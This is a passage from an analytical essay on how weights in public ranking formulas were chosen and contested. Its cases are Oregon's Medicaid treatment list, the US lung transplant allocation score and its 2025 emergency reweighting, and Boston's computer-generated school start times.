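| Splints for the jaw joint | $99 | 0.16 | 5 | 376 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 377 |

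All four treatments cost roughly $120 per quality-adjusted life year. An ectopic pregnancy, which develops outside the womb, can kill the woman, and surgery gains her about 34 quality-adjusted years. Capping a tooth gains about a third of a year, but 105 caps cost the same as one operation and together also gain about 34 years. Anyone who would rather save the woman has to reject either the figures or the assumption that small benefits to many people can equal a large benefit to one person.

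There were good reasons to reject the figures. If capping a tooth gained 0.04 instead of 0.08, it would cost twice as much per year of health and rank well below both operations. The survey could hardly show which number was right, because none of its symptom descriptions mentioned teeth. The closest was "pain in your ear or trouble hearing", shortened from an earlier Californian survey question that had also covered teeth and jaws.

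Other weights were odd. According to *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), an appendix to OTA's report, 38 per cent of respondents gave some logically inconsistent answers. Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea lowered a person's quality-of-life score by 0.370, almost the same as a bad burn over large areas of the body (0.372). Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma lowered it by only 0.114, about half as much as being overweight or having acne.

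How the survey staff calculated the weights probably explains some of this. They asked about some problems in combinations and removed one problem at a time, so the weight for losing consciousness measured only the effect of adding it to three severe limitations. Using a walker or wheelchair came last in its series, and respondents compared it with the best possible health. It lowered the score by 0.373, compared with 0.060 in California.

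DiPrete and Coffman, who worked on the list, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007) that the results conflicted substantially with the judgement of every member of the commission. Their example is the treatment of crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking, which ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. They conclude that such a formula can measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. This is only partly right, because the net benefit in the formula did reflect importance. It gave surgery for appendicitis twelve times the value of a capped tooth for each year the benefit lasted. Dividing by cost then cancelled the difference, although the law called for a ranking by importance and comparative benefit and did not mention price.

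### Categories and hand moves

The commission dropped the formula and started with 17 broad categories of care. Each member rated the categories from 1 to 10 on their value to society, their value to a person who might need them and how necessary they were to a basic package. The members compared and discussed their ratings, revised them and agreed on a final order. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, followed by maternity care, treatments that prevent death without full recovery, and preventive care for children. Infertility services came fifteenth, and treatments that bring little or no improvement came last.

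The members drew on 12 public hearings and 47 community meetings. About 1,000 people attended the meetings, but more than two-thirds of them worked in health care. OTA doubted that a more typical audience would have expressed different values.

The commission then sorted the 709 pairs into the categories and ranked them within each category by net benefit, so the doctors' estimates and the telephone survey still affected the order. Finally, the members went through the list line by line and moved pairs by hand. They used their professional judgement, their reading of what the public valued, and sometimes cost, but didn't assign weights to them.

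Commission staff thought that this last step had moved about a quarter of the pairs. OTA compared the lists before and after the step and found that 53 per cent of the pairs had moved at least 25 lines and 24 per cent at least 100. The moves brought 30 pairs above the funding line, including treatments for Lyme disease and gout, and took 30 others below it, including breast reconstruction after cancer. In the final list, a pair's rank correlated more strongly with its category (0.85) than with its net benefit (0.47).

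The largest moves could determine whether a group of patients got treatment at all. When the members adjusted the list, they moved liver transplants for cirrhosis caused by alcohol from line 263 to line 690. Transplants for other cirrhosis ended up at line 366, although the success rates were similar. Some people at the community meetings had wanted to give low priority to illnesses linked to lifestyle, which may explain the move, but the list did not show how much their view had counted.

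### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had come into effect the month before. His department found considerable evidence that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's.

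The survey weights could cause this. A treatment that saves a patient's life and restores perfect health gains one quality-adjusted year for each year the patient lives. If the patient survives but needs a wheelchair, Oregon's weight reduces the gain to 0.627, so saving that patient looks like a worse use of the same money. The department also objected to basing the weights on healthy people's answers. The commission itself had reported that Oregonians who had experienced a problem tended to consider it less severe than others did, and OTA found a significant difference of this kind for 12 of the 29 limitations and symptoms.

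The survey's effect on the list is harder to judge. Oregon had calculated that replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places, and one of them 161. The department considered this an appreciable effect. OTA tested a narrower change, using only the answers of people who had experienced each problem. It ranked services by category and net benefit, without moving any by hand. Three condition-treatment pairs gained coverage and three lost it. Correcting the bias this way would have changed coverage for few patients.

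Besides objecting to the survey, the department told Oregon to redo the ranking without manually moving treatments up or down based on "quality of life" or "ability to function". It also challenged the distinction between alcoholic and other cirrhosis. Bodenheimer calls the grounds for the refusal somewhat questionable and reports that some people in Oregon suspected President Bush, who was seeking re-election, feared being labelled the "rationing president". Sullivan wrote that disabled people's organizations had objected strongly and that Oregon would have faced a lawsuit.

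The commission removed the survey data and redid the ranking. Accounts of the new method differ, perhaps because they describe successive versions. Bodenheimer writes that the commission scored each pair on the chances of death or disability with and without treatment. DiPrete and Coffman say that federal officials allowed only two factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. According to the state's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*, a computer sorted the pairs by those two factors and the commission then adjusted about 75 per cent of the lines by hand.

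The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and it began on 1 February 1994. About 85 per cent of the items had almost the same rank as before the refusal. Commissioners who could move three-quarters of the lines could also restore much of the old order, so this similarity may not mean that the ranking was robust. DiPrete and Coffman write that the commissioners' judgement brought many of the public's values back into the list, including those from the telephone survey. Federal lawyers had been able to measure the survey's influence when it was a set of numbers, but not once it affected the list through the commissioners' opinions.

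Legislators could see the ranking and choose how far down the list to pay, but the federal government limited that choice. In 1997 they tried to cover fewer treatments by moving the cutoff from line 581 to line 574, and the federal government allowed a move only to 578. Doctors had more freedom. By then 87 per cent of patients belonged to health plans that received a fixed payment per member, and the plans' medical directors often approved treatments below the cutoff.

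### Repair or rescue

According to DiPrete and Coffman, the commission changed its method to correct a bad assumption that the formula had exposed. Hadorn attributed the change to the "rule of rescue", the duty people feel to save an identifiable person from death if they can, whatever the cost. He argued that any ranking by cost-effectiveness was bound to conflict with that feeling.

The commission had reason to revise the list, but it left some of the worst faults in place. The net benefit calculation included the faulty survey weights until the federal government ordered the commission to remove them. The new list also introduced absurdities. One line below the coverage cutoff combined a hormone disorder that may need no treatment with Schmidt's syndrome, which is fatal without a cheap and completely effective treatment. For some tendon problems, the plan would have covered surgery but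 not the medical treatment that doctors normally try first.

Hadorn was right that cost-effectiveness had lost most of its influence. In 1991, a third of the condition-treatment pairs that cost less than $1,000 fell below the funding cutoff, compared with 17 per cent of all pairs. Of the pairs in the top category, where treatment prevents death and brings full recovery, 80 per cent ranked in the first 99.

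But a rule of rescue doesn't explain why the commission put maternity care second, or why it ranked contraception and preventive dentistry above hip replacements. It also doesn't fit many of the changes the members made by hand. They moved down liver transplants for liver cancer and some bone marrow transplants for lymphoma, even though both were attempts to save people who would otherwise die. Of the 25 pairs that cost $100,000 or more, 15 dropped at least 100 lines. The members seem to have cared most about how much a treatment helped each patient and about preventing illness, but they also gave some weight to price.

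Oregon's later experience also suggests that a formula could have worked. In 2006 the commission adopted a new formula that multiplies a category weight by scores for the harm a condition does, the effectiveness of treatment and the need for medical services. Cost only breaks ties. Maternity and newborn care has a weight of 100, prevention 95 and the treatment of fatal conditions 40, although a fatal illness can still rank high because the formula also counts the healthy years lost to it. The State of Oregon reports that the commission had to move fewer than 5 per cent of the lines by hand. Its members could accept a calculated ranking once the weights expressed their priorities.

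## Weights for lung transplants in the United States, 2019 to 2026

A computer ranks patients waiting for lungs afresh for every donor, and hospitals have only hours to act. People therefore cannot review each list and move entries that seem out of place, as Oregon's commissioners could with treatments, and have to put their judgements into the formula beforehand. The American formula in force since March 2023 is a weighted sum, and its designers showed in public how different weights would change the number of deaths. In November 2025 the transplant network's board changed the weights by emergency vote, although every member of its expert committee who voted had advised against it.

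### The score and the people who control it

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for sharing donated organs. Its Lung Transplantation Committee, whose volunteers include transplant doctors and patient representatives, drafts the rules for lungs, and the network's board of directors votes on them. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network. The non-profit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) began running the network in the 1980s. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) simulates the effects of proposed rules.

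Under the old rules, the computer sorted patients into 36 classes and ranked them within each class. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explained to the board that a class could end 250 nautical miles (about 290 miles) from the donor. A very sick patient at 251 nautical miles could therefore rank behind a healthier one at 249. In 2018 the board decided to replace such boundaries with points, and lungs were the first organ to change.

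The new composite allocation score has a maximum of 100 points:

| Attribute | What earns points | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | A short life expectancy without a transplant | 25 |
| Outcome after transplant | A long life expectancy with one | 25 |
| Biological disadvantage | A blood type, antibodies or a height that rules out many donors | 15 (5 each) |
| Patient access | Being under 18 when joining the list (20), or having once donated an organ while alive (5) | 25 |
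| Placement efficiency | A short distance between the donor's hospital and the transplant hospital | 10 |

Each rating scale runs from 0 to 100. Waiting-list survival has a weight of 25 per cent, so a patient rated 75.608 on it gets 18.902 points. The patient with the highest total gets the first offer.

The committee gave the two survival attributes differently shaped scales for ethical reasons. If a patient can expect to live d of the next 365 days without a transplant, the points are

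25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

This curve rises more steeply as d falls. The committee reasoned that a patient with four days left loses a quarter of her remaining chances in a day, while a patient with a hundred days left loses one per cent. The scale for survival after a transplant is linear, 25 × s/1,826, where s is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the five years after the operation. The committee chose a linear scale because it wanted the most life from each pair of lungs, and every day counts equally toward that goal.

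### Weights from old rankings and from a survey

The committee first wanted to know what weights the old rules implied. None had ever been written down, but years of computer-generated rankings showed which patients the rules put ahead of others. Analysts from UNOS and the Research Triangle Institute used revealed preference analysis, which infers implicit weights from past choices. They used a statistical model to compare the patient ranked first with everyone below, then the second with everyone further down, and so on through thousands of rankings, and to estimate the weights that would best reproduce the order.

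For adult donors, the model gave proximity 81 per cent of the weight, medical priority 10 per cent, blood type 5 per cent and age 4 per cent. People had known that distance mattered a great deal, but they had never had a number to debate. In UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, the policy strategist James Alcorn recalls that "many folks were shocked to see how heavily it was weighted." The figure is approximate because a weighted sum cannot exactly reproduce a rule that sorts first by distance zone and then by medical need. Even so, the weighted sum was 80 to 90 per cent correlated with the real rankings.

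The second source was an AHP exercise in 2020, in which 196 people compared the attributes two at a time. UNOS chose the method because patients and donor families could use it as easily as doctors. The participants gave high priority to children, survival and patients who are hard to match. They gave efficiency lower priority, except for participants connected with organ procurement organizations, which recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals.

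The sample was small and self-selected, and the published figures are not fully consistent. Miller and Alcorn report about a quarter of the weight for each survival attribute, 20 per cent for children, about 12 per cent for former living donors and 10 per cent for efficiency. This leaves 8 per cent for biological disadvantage, but elsewhere they write that participants gave it about 40 per cent. The exercise was probably a better guide to the rough order of people's priorities than to any single weight.

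### The MIT dashboard

Transplant committees usually pick some weights, have SRTR simulate the results, and revise the weights if they dislike the results. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and UNOS built a dashboard that instead let users set the outcomes they wanted and returned the weights that would come closest to producing them (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023, *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*).

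This is hard to do directly because testing even one set of weights takes a slow simulation. The team's method has four steps:

1. Draw many sets of weights at random.
2. Simulate each set with SRTR's program, which replays the waiting list and donors of 2009 to 2011.
3. Fit a simple formula to the results for each outcome, such as deaths ≈ β₁w₁ + … + β₆w₆ + γ, where the w's are the weights and the other numbers come from regression.
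4. Search for the weights that minimize deaths, according to these formulas, while meeting every target.

The fourth step takes seconds because the formulas replace the simulation. In one example, a user asks for as few deaths as possible, a median journey of no more than 200 nautical miles, and a transplant rate for children under 12 that is no lower than the existing one. The dashboard returns weights that would cut deaths from 1,077 to 932 and meet both targets. If no weights can meet all the targets, the dashboard adds up how far each set misses them, relative to the size of each target, and returns the set with the lowest total.

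The team used the tool to plot waiting-list deaths against the distance lungs travel. Each point on the curve is the policy with the fewest deaths for a given limit on distance, among policies that do not widen the gaps between groups of patients. Some policies on the curve kept the median distance of the old rules and avoided more than 100 deaths a year. The curve bent near a placement efficiency weight of 10 per cent. Lower weights sent lungs further and saved few additional patients, while higher weights shortened journeys but caused deaths to rise quickly.

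SRTR then ran full simulations of weights around the bend, with equal weights on the two survival attributes:

| Simulated result | Old rules | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 | 283 | 236 |
| Lungs expected to fly | 81% | 79% | 73% | 69% |

These results are less clear-cut than the curve. Raising the weight from 10 to 15 per cent would lead to nine more deaths and shorten the median journey by 70 nautical miles, or about 8 miles per death. Raising it again to 20 per cent would add eleven deaths and save 47 miles, or about 4 miles per death. Someone more concerned about long flights could have defended 15 per cent, and where a curve seems to bend also depends on how one draws the axes. The analysis showed that all of these weights would result in far fewer deaths than the old rules,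 but choosing among them still required a judgment about how many miles are worth a life.

For blood type, the team estimated the results of 10,000 policies with random weights. Patients with type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, but patients with other blood types can accept those lungs too. As the weight on biological disadvantage rose, type O patients got more transplants and everyone else got fewer. High enough weights created new inequalities. Miller and Alcorn report that a weight above 10 per cent risked leaving patients with types A and AB worse off than those with O and B.

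### The weights of March 2023

The committee proposed weights of 25, 25, 15, 25 and 10. The board considered the proposal in December 2021, after two months of public comment, and the score went into use on 9 March 2023. Several kinds of evidence supported most of the weights. The survey, the bend in the curve and SRTR's simulations all suggested 10 per cent for efficiency. The survey suggested 20 per cent for children, and raising that weight further made little difference in the simulations.

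The committee gave equal weight to survival on the waiting list and survival after transplant because this produced the best combined survival and because most survey participants had wanted it. Giving waiting-list survival twice the weight of post-transplant survival would have reduced simulated waiting-list deaths from 260 to 231.

The members gave former living donors a weight of 5 per cent, rather than the survey's figure of about 12. One reason was that the extra weight would have to come from other attributes. This was little cause for concern, because almost no one waiting for lungs has been a living donor. Nearly every patient scores 0 on this attribute, and the order of those patients would stay the same if the other weights shrank in proportion.

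A rating scale caused more trouble than any weight. The committee put blood type, antibodies and height on one steep curve, which gives few points to anyone who can accept half of all donors. A type O patient therefore earned only about 5 × (100^0.5 − 1)/99 = 0.45 of the 5 points available for blood type. The network corrected the rules for blood type in September 2023, six months after the launch, and by 2025 type O earned all 5 points. The weight on blood type stayed at 5 per cent throughout. Choosing a steep curve was as much a value judgement as choosing that weight, although Miller and Alcorn wrote that a common curve moved the question from ethics to "objective and measurable medical criteria."

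*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of the first national and multicentre studies, reports more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths, with no drop in short-term survival after the operation. Access seems to have improved for women, short patients and some patients with many antibodies. Patients with type O blood were still at a disadvantage, and lungs travelled further, as the simulations had predicted.

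The size of the improvement is less certain. MedPath's *New lung allocation system reduces waitlist deaths by 75% since 2023 implementation* describes a study, led by Mary Raddawi of Columbia University, of 24,368 patients. The same report also describes patients as three times less likely to die, which would be a fall of two-thirds rather than 75%. The study goes back to 2015, so a rule change in 2017 may account for part of the improvement.

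### Lungs that bypass the ranking

The score's weights have their intended effect only if people follow the ranking. Staff at an organ procurement organization are supposed to offer the lungs to the first patient's hospital, then the second's, and so on. If they skip patients and place the lungs further down the list, the network calls this allocation out of sequence. According to HRSA, about 15 per cent of lungs were placed this way in 2024.

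Time pressure partly explains why staff skip patients on the list. A committee member pointed out that each hospital has an hour to answer the first notice and then half an hour for each of its patients who reaches the front, so working through the first 20 patients could take 11 hours. When many different hospitals appear near the top, staff may prefer to phone one that will accept the lung. Some members thought a certain amount of skipping was necessary, because a lung that nobody accepts in time is wasted.

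In October 2025 the committee was working on a different problem, the long waits of type O patients. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, HRSA then documented a rise in out-of-sequence allocation that coincided with the new score. The board told the committee to deal with the rise first, because allocating lungs out of sequence could undo any correction for blood type.

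HRSA's best evidence came from comparing regions. Its representative told the committee that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation a lot, and that the West, where little had changed, was different. This pattern makes it plausible that wider sharing led to more skipping. The agency was also worried about lawsuits over skipped patients, which were using up money meant for patient care.

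But out-of-sequence allocation was already falling. Members noticed that compliance had improved over the previous two months with no change to the score, and HRSA's data showed out-of-sequence rates for lungs approaching those from before 2023. Procurement staff may have followed the ranking more closely because the agency was watching, in which case the improvement might not last. Still, the decline showed that they could do so without new weights.

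### The emergency vote

OPTN (2025) recorded on 13 November that the committee had suggested several alternatives, including waiting for a network-wide plan against out-of-sequence allocation and introducing efficiency measures that the board had already approved but not implemented. The board asked for a policy proposal by 20 November.

On 17 November the members looked at simulations of three new rating scales for distance (OPTN, 2025). With the second scale and a weight of 15 per cent, the median journey would be about 100 nautical miles shorter, and the first 25 places would typically include 14 hospitals instead of 16. Waiting-list deaths would rise slightly, by less than the margin of error. Children would lose less than under the other scales, but short patients, many of them women, might get fewer transplants. The third scale looked worse, with deaths rising even at a weight of 10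 per cent.

An SRTR representative warned that the change might even increase out-of-sequence allocation, as hospitals tried to make up for the offers that their short and type O patients had lost. All twelve members who voted wanted to leave the score alone and keep monitoring. The vice chair then asked which option they would pick if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose the second scale with a weight of 15 per cent, and three abstained.

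Three days later the board adopted the fallback by 30 votes to 2. OPTN (2025) noted in the meeting summary that the committee had "unanimously expressed discomfort" with changing the system at that time. The executive committee later described the vote as a response to a directive from HRSA, according to OPTN (2026).

The board used an emergency procedure that let it act before asking for public comment, but the change took effect more than five months later, on 7 May 2026. That would have left time for a two-month comment period like the one held on the original weights in 2021.

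### What the new formula does

The board's resolution raises the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent and reduces all the others in proportion, so each survival attribute falls from 25 to 23.61 per cent. According to OPTN's policy paper, the decision also included a new distance scale, which the resolution does not mention. The new scale matters much more than the new weight.

The old score had two distance scales, worth 5 points each. Beyond about 90 nautical miles, where d is the distance, they simplify to

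travel = 5 × (1 − (21.15d + 7,411) / 116,989)

proximity = 5 × 0.875 / (1 + e^(0.0025(d − 1,500)))

The travel scale represented cost. It dropped sharply between about 45 and 90 nautical miles, where teams switch from driving to flying, and then declined gradually, because a long flight costs only a little more than a short one. The two formulas give 4.59 + 4.25 = 8.84 points at 100 nautical miles and 3.78 + 3.40 = 7.18 points at 1,000, so a patient at the nearer hospital was only 1.66 points ahead.

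The new scale is a chain of straight lines. It gives 15 × 0.88 = 13.2 points at 100 nautical miles. Between 400 and 1,000 the formula is

15 × (0.85 − 0.001 × (d − 400))

which gives 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points at 1,000. The gap is now 9.45 points. Combining each weight with each scale separates the two changes:

| Weight and scale | Points at 100 | Points at 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight, old scales | 8.84 | 7.18 | 1.66 |
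| New weight, old scales | 13.26 | 10.77 | 2.49 |
| Old weight, new scale | 8.80 | 2.50 | 6.30 |
| New weight, new scale | 13.20 | 3.75 | 9.45 |

The new weight alone would have made the gap 1.5 times as large, and the new scale alone almost four times as large. Together they make it 5.7 times as large. Anyone who read only that the weight on efficiency had risen from 10 to 15 per cent would have badly underestimated the change.

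The other formulas convert the points into survival time. Under the old score, being 900 nautical miles closer counted the same as 121 more days of expected life after a transplant (1.66/25 × 1,826). It now counts the same as 731 days, or two years (9.45/23.61 × 1,826).

The effect on urgent cases is also large. Suppose two patients differ only in distance and urgency, and the one at 100 nautical miles can expect to survive the coming year without a transplant. Under the old score, the patient at 1,000 nautical miles came first if she could expect to live less than about 257 days of that year. Under the new score, that limit is about 97 days.

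Over shorter distances, almost nothing has changed. A patient at 100 nautical miles used to be 0.41 points ahead of one at 400 and is now 0.45 points ahead. The board has made it much harder for a patient to get lungs from another part of the country, without bringing back the old boundary at 250 nautical miles.

### Objections and support

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient organization, wrote to HRSA and the network in February with the support of 17 other groups. It asked why the board had overridden the committee and argued that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself. The foundation says it received no reply and resubmitted the letter through a formal channel. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also objected to the emergency procedure and to the lack of evidence that the change would work.

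The most specific criticism came from 14 directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington State, in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. They cited an analysis by Valapour and colleagues, which found that, after adjustment, West Coast hospitals already had about 30 per cent fewer available donors than Midwestern ones. Under the new formula, the gap between the best and worst placed hospitals would more than double. This is plausible, because a hospital on the coast has ocean on one side and needs to draw on donors far inland. Papalexopoulos and colleagues thank one of the signatories, Erika Lease, for helping to bring their analysis into the committee's original work.

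Many patients wrote about the loss of "five points" from medical criteria and asked the board to restore them. One woman, who received lungs in 1999 at a hospital four hours from her home, feared for people who live far from a transplant centre. The score measures the distance between the donor hospital and the transplant hospital, so how far a patient lives from either does not affect it. If the network restored the five points but kept the new scale, most of the change would remain.

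Not every doctor opposed the change. Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution but commented in a personal capacity, first criticized it and then partly reversed his view. He argued that the old score rewarded hospitals for listing patients at the most extreme stage of illness, and that giving distance more weight might weaken that incentive and save more years of life in the long run, even if waiting-list deaths rose at first. He also correctly noted that reducing the medical weights proportionally leaves their ratios unchanged. His main argument is a prediction about how hospitals will respond, for which neither he nor the board offered a simulation.

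Comments closed on 3 July 2026. As of September, the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) thanked people for writing and reported no decision. Under the resolution, the change expires in May 2027, twelve months after it took effect, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

The results may be difficult to judge by then. HRSA told the committee that two months of data would show whether compliance was improving. But SRTR warned that deaths on the waiting list are so rare that a real increase could take much longer to detect. OPTN (2026) recorded that in June 2026 a board member asked for out-of-sequence figures for each organ so that she could evaluate the lung change, and that HRSA was still building the system to display them.

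### Whether showing the tradeoffs protected the committee's choice

The board had the authority to change any weight, and the published tradeoffs did not stop it, but they probably limited the harm. The simulations gave the committee grounds to advise the board against the third scale and against weights above 15 per cent, and the board accepted the version that committee members considered least harmful. But by naming a fallback, the committee also gave the board a finished policy that it could adopt and present as the experts' choice.

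The change was also easy because the score is a weighted sum, so the board needed only a few new numbers. Revising 36 classes of patients would have meant rewriting the rules. HRSA's representative said that one purpose of the system was to make adjustments simpler when problems appeared. The committee and its analysts had spent more than two years choosing the weights, and the board changed them within weeks of asking for options.

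The larger weakness was that the committee's evidence did not cover what the board cared about in 2025, which was the share of lungs that staff would place out of sequence. The MIT curve compared deaths with distance. Papalexopoulos and colleagues do not list that share among the dashboard's outcomes, although people had warned during the 2021 consultation that the score might miss logistical problems. The new simulations used journey length and the number of hospitals near the top of the list as stand-ins. The board therefore had a rough estimate of the possible harm from its decision, but nobody had estimated the benefit, which was how many fewer patients would be skipped.

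Even so, the public learned more from the written formula than from the American nuclear waste decision. The Secretary of Energy could recommend the lowest-ranked site without saying which tradeoffs he rejected, but the transplant board had to publish its new numbers. Anyone can calculate from them that 900 nautical miles now carry the same weight as two years of life after a transplant, though neither the resolution nor the policy paper includes that figure.

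## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

Oregon's commissioners had a list of treatments to rank and the lung committee had a list of patients, but a school district that wants new start times has no ready list of options. Each option is a complete schedule with a time for every school, and even ten schools with three possible times each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. A computer has to search for good ones, so the weights in the search also determine which options officials see. In December 2017 Boston published one schedule and withdrew it about two weeks later. In 2021 two of that schedule's designers helped San Francisco change its start times with a tool that let officials explore thousands of schedules.

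### Why schools start at different times

One bus can serve two or three schools in a morning if they start far enough apart. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, explain that many districts save money this way, often with start times of about 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so some schools must start early and others late. Teenagers' body clocks keep them from falling asleep early, so American paediatricians advise against starting high school before 8:30. But young children who start late may travel home in the dark, and those who start early finish while their parents are still at work.

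Boston had last set its school start times in 1990. Schools were supposed to rotate through the three slots every five years, but nobody enforced this. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, and elementary schools started later in wealthier neighbourhoods. Transport took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget.

Surveying families did not settle which start times to choose. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the School Committee, reports a survey of 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, who liked 8:00 to 8:30 best. Among the 76 parents who replied at one large elementary school, at least one liked and one disliked every possible time. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that raising the city's satisfaction score by one point could require dozens of extra buses and cost tens of millions of dollars.

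### The Boston model

The district held a competition for a better way to plan its buses and start times. The winners were Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at MIT, and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. Their model gives every schedule a cost, and a lower cost is better:

cost = Σ c(S, t) + Σ c(S, t, S′, t′)

The first sum covers single schools, and c(S, t) measures the objection to school S starting at time t. To discourage early high school starts, for example, an analyst can set c(S, t) to the number of high school students at S if t is before 8:00 and to zero otherwise. The second sum covers pairs of schools and measures how badly their bus trips fit together, including whether one bus can make both trips and how long it would wait or drive empty between them. Each objective has its own function of this form, and the model takes a weighted average of these functions.

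The best start time for one school depends on the times of the others, which makes the best schedule hard to find. The program starts with any schedule, picks some schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the rest fixed, and repeats this until it finds no more improvements. On artificial districts, its schedules were close to the best possible.

District officials chose the objectives after surveys and meetings that began in 2016. They wanted as many high school students as possible to start after 8:00 and as few elementary students as possible to finish after 4:00. They also wanted to give priority to schools with many special education students and to move money from buses to classrooms, and to do all of this equitably. The law professor Ellen Goodman describes the process in a two-part essay in The Regulatory Review, which ends with *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires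 a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). In the first part, she writes that administrators told the School Committee which goals had lost out, including "minimizing overall change in the system".

The mathematics did not require this omission. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) measures the harm of a change by how many minutes a school's start time moves, and that number would fit into the first sum of the Boston model. Even this measure might have penalized large moves too lightly for Boston, because it treats moving one school by two hours as no worse than moving eight schools by 15 minutes. A district worried about the largest moves would need a penalty that grows faster than the number of minutes, or a limit on how far any start time can move.

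The researchers explored tens of thousands of tradeoffs for the district, and officials picked a scenario labelled "Optimal". These were its predicted effects, according to Bertsimas and colleagues and to the figures that WGBH (2017), a Boston broadcaster, reported from the district:

| | Old schedule | Proposed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
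| White elementary students starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |

Estimates of the yearly savings ranged from $12 million to $18 million, but the changes would have caused upheaval. The team's later paper, *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, reports that 85 per cent of schools would have had a new start time, with a median change of one hour.

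### Sixteen days in December

The School Committee voted unanimously on 6 December 2017, but accounts differ on what it approved. According to Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018*, it adopted the new schedule. Bertsimas and colleagues write that it approved a policy that all future schedules should optimize the district's criteria. Most parents learned their own school's time only the next evening, when the district released the list.

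In *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017), WBUR counted 17 schools that would open at least two hours earlier. At the Mendell elementary school, the day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10, and a father who worked long hours as a lawyer expected his five-year-old to spend 11 hours a day at school. The Henderson School, which teaches children with and without disabilities together, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Its parents were puzzled because the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students. One Henderson father, whose three-year-old had a feeding tube, said it already took the family almost two hours to get out of the house. The district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to rerun the scheduling program for a single school.

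At a hearing on 13 December, a single mother of five told the committee that she could not afford after-school care. Another parent said, "Your algorithm does not value our kids", according to a Boston Herald report quoted in QUEST's *School committee members call for board to ‘revisit’ bell times* (2017). She had a point, because the district's objectives counted it as a harm if a young child finished after 4:00 but not if the child started at 7:15. Superintendent Tommy Chang had cited research supporting earlier elementary starts, but at the hearing he and committee members acknowledged that there was little research on starts this early.

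Chang withdrew the schedule on 22 December. In his letter, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the schedule had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district had decided not to minimize this disruption. It kept the bus routes and runs about 50 fewer buses as a result.

The consultation had asked people about goals without telling them the trade-offs. Few parents understood that later high school starts would mean earlier elementary starts, according to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018). Support for later high school starts was therefore weak evidence of how early a start parents would accept for a six-year-old in return. Bertsimas and colleagues wrote that their method lets leaders rely on "an objective standard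 agreed upon by the community", but the community had agreed on broad aims at most, and officials still had to set the weights.

### Whether the old schedule was less fair

The MIT professor Joichi Ito, the designers' best-known defender, had first sided with the protesters. He co-signed an op-ed, published on the day of the withdrawal, that blamed the city's political process. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito describes how the designers later showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, in a school system where only about 15 per cent of families are. He came to see the plan as an attempt to correct a schedule that favoured the privileged.

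This defence is strong for high schools. Poorer students were more likely than others to start before 7:30, and the plan would have almost eliminated early starts. The defence also looks good when students of all ages are counted together. Under the old schedule, 39 per cent of white students started between 8:00 and 9:00, while the plan would have given about 54 per cent of every major racial group a start in that hour.

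For elementary schools the defence is much weaker. Chang told the hearing that the old schedule privileged white children because so few of them started before 8:00. The plan would have removed that gap by sending almost half of every group to school before 8:00. More black and Latino children would have started that early than before, so by Chang's own measure they would have been worse off, although more equal to white children. The case for the plan also relied on conflicting views of what a good time is. The objectives treated late elementary finishes as a problem, but the evidence of unfairness treated later elementary starts in wealthy neighbourhoods as an advantage.

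Civil rights groups also objected. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, issued with the local branch of the NAACP and an East Boston community group, pointed out that more than two-thirds of black and Latino elementary students would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. Their parents more often had low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, so the same change would hurt them more. The protesters in the photograph were therefore a poor guide to who would have lost. Poorer families had also been less likely to answer the district's survey.

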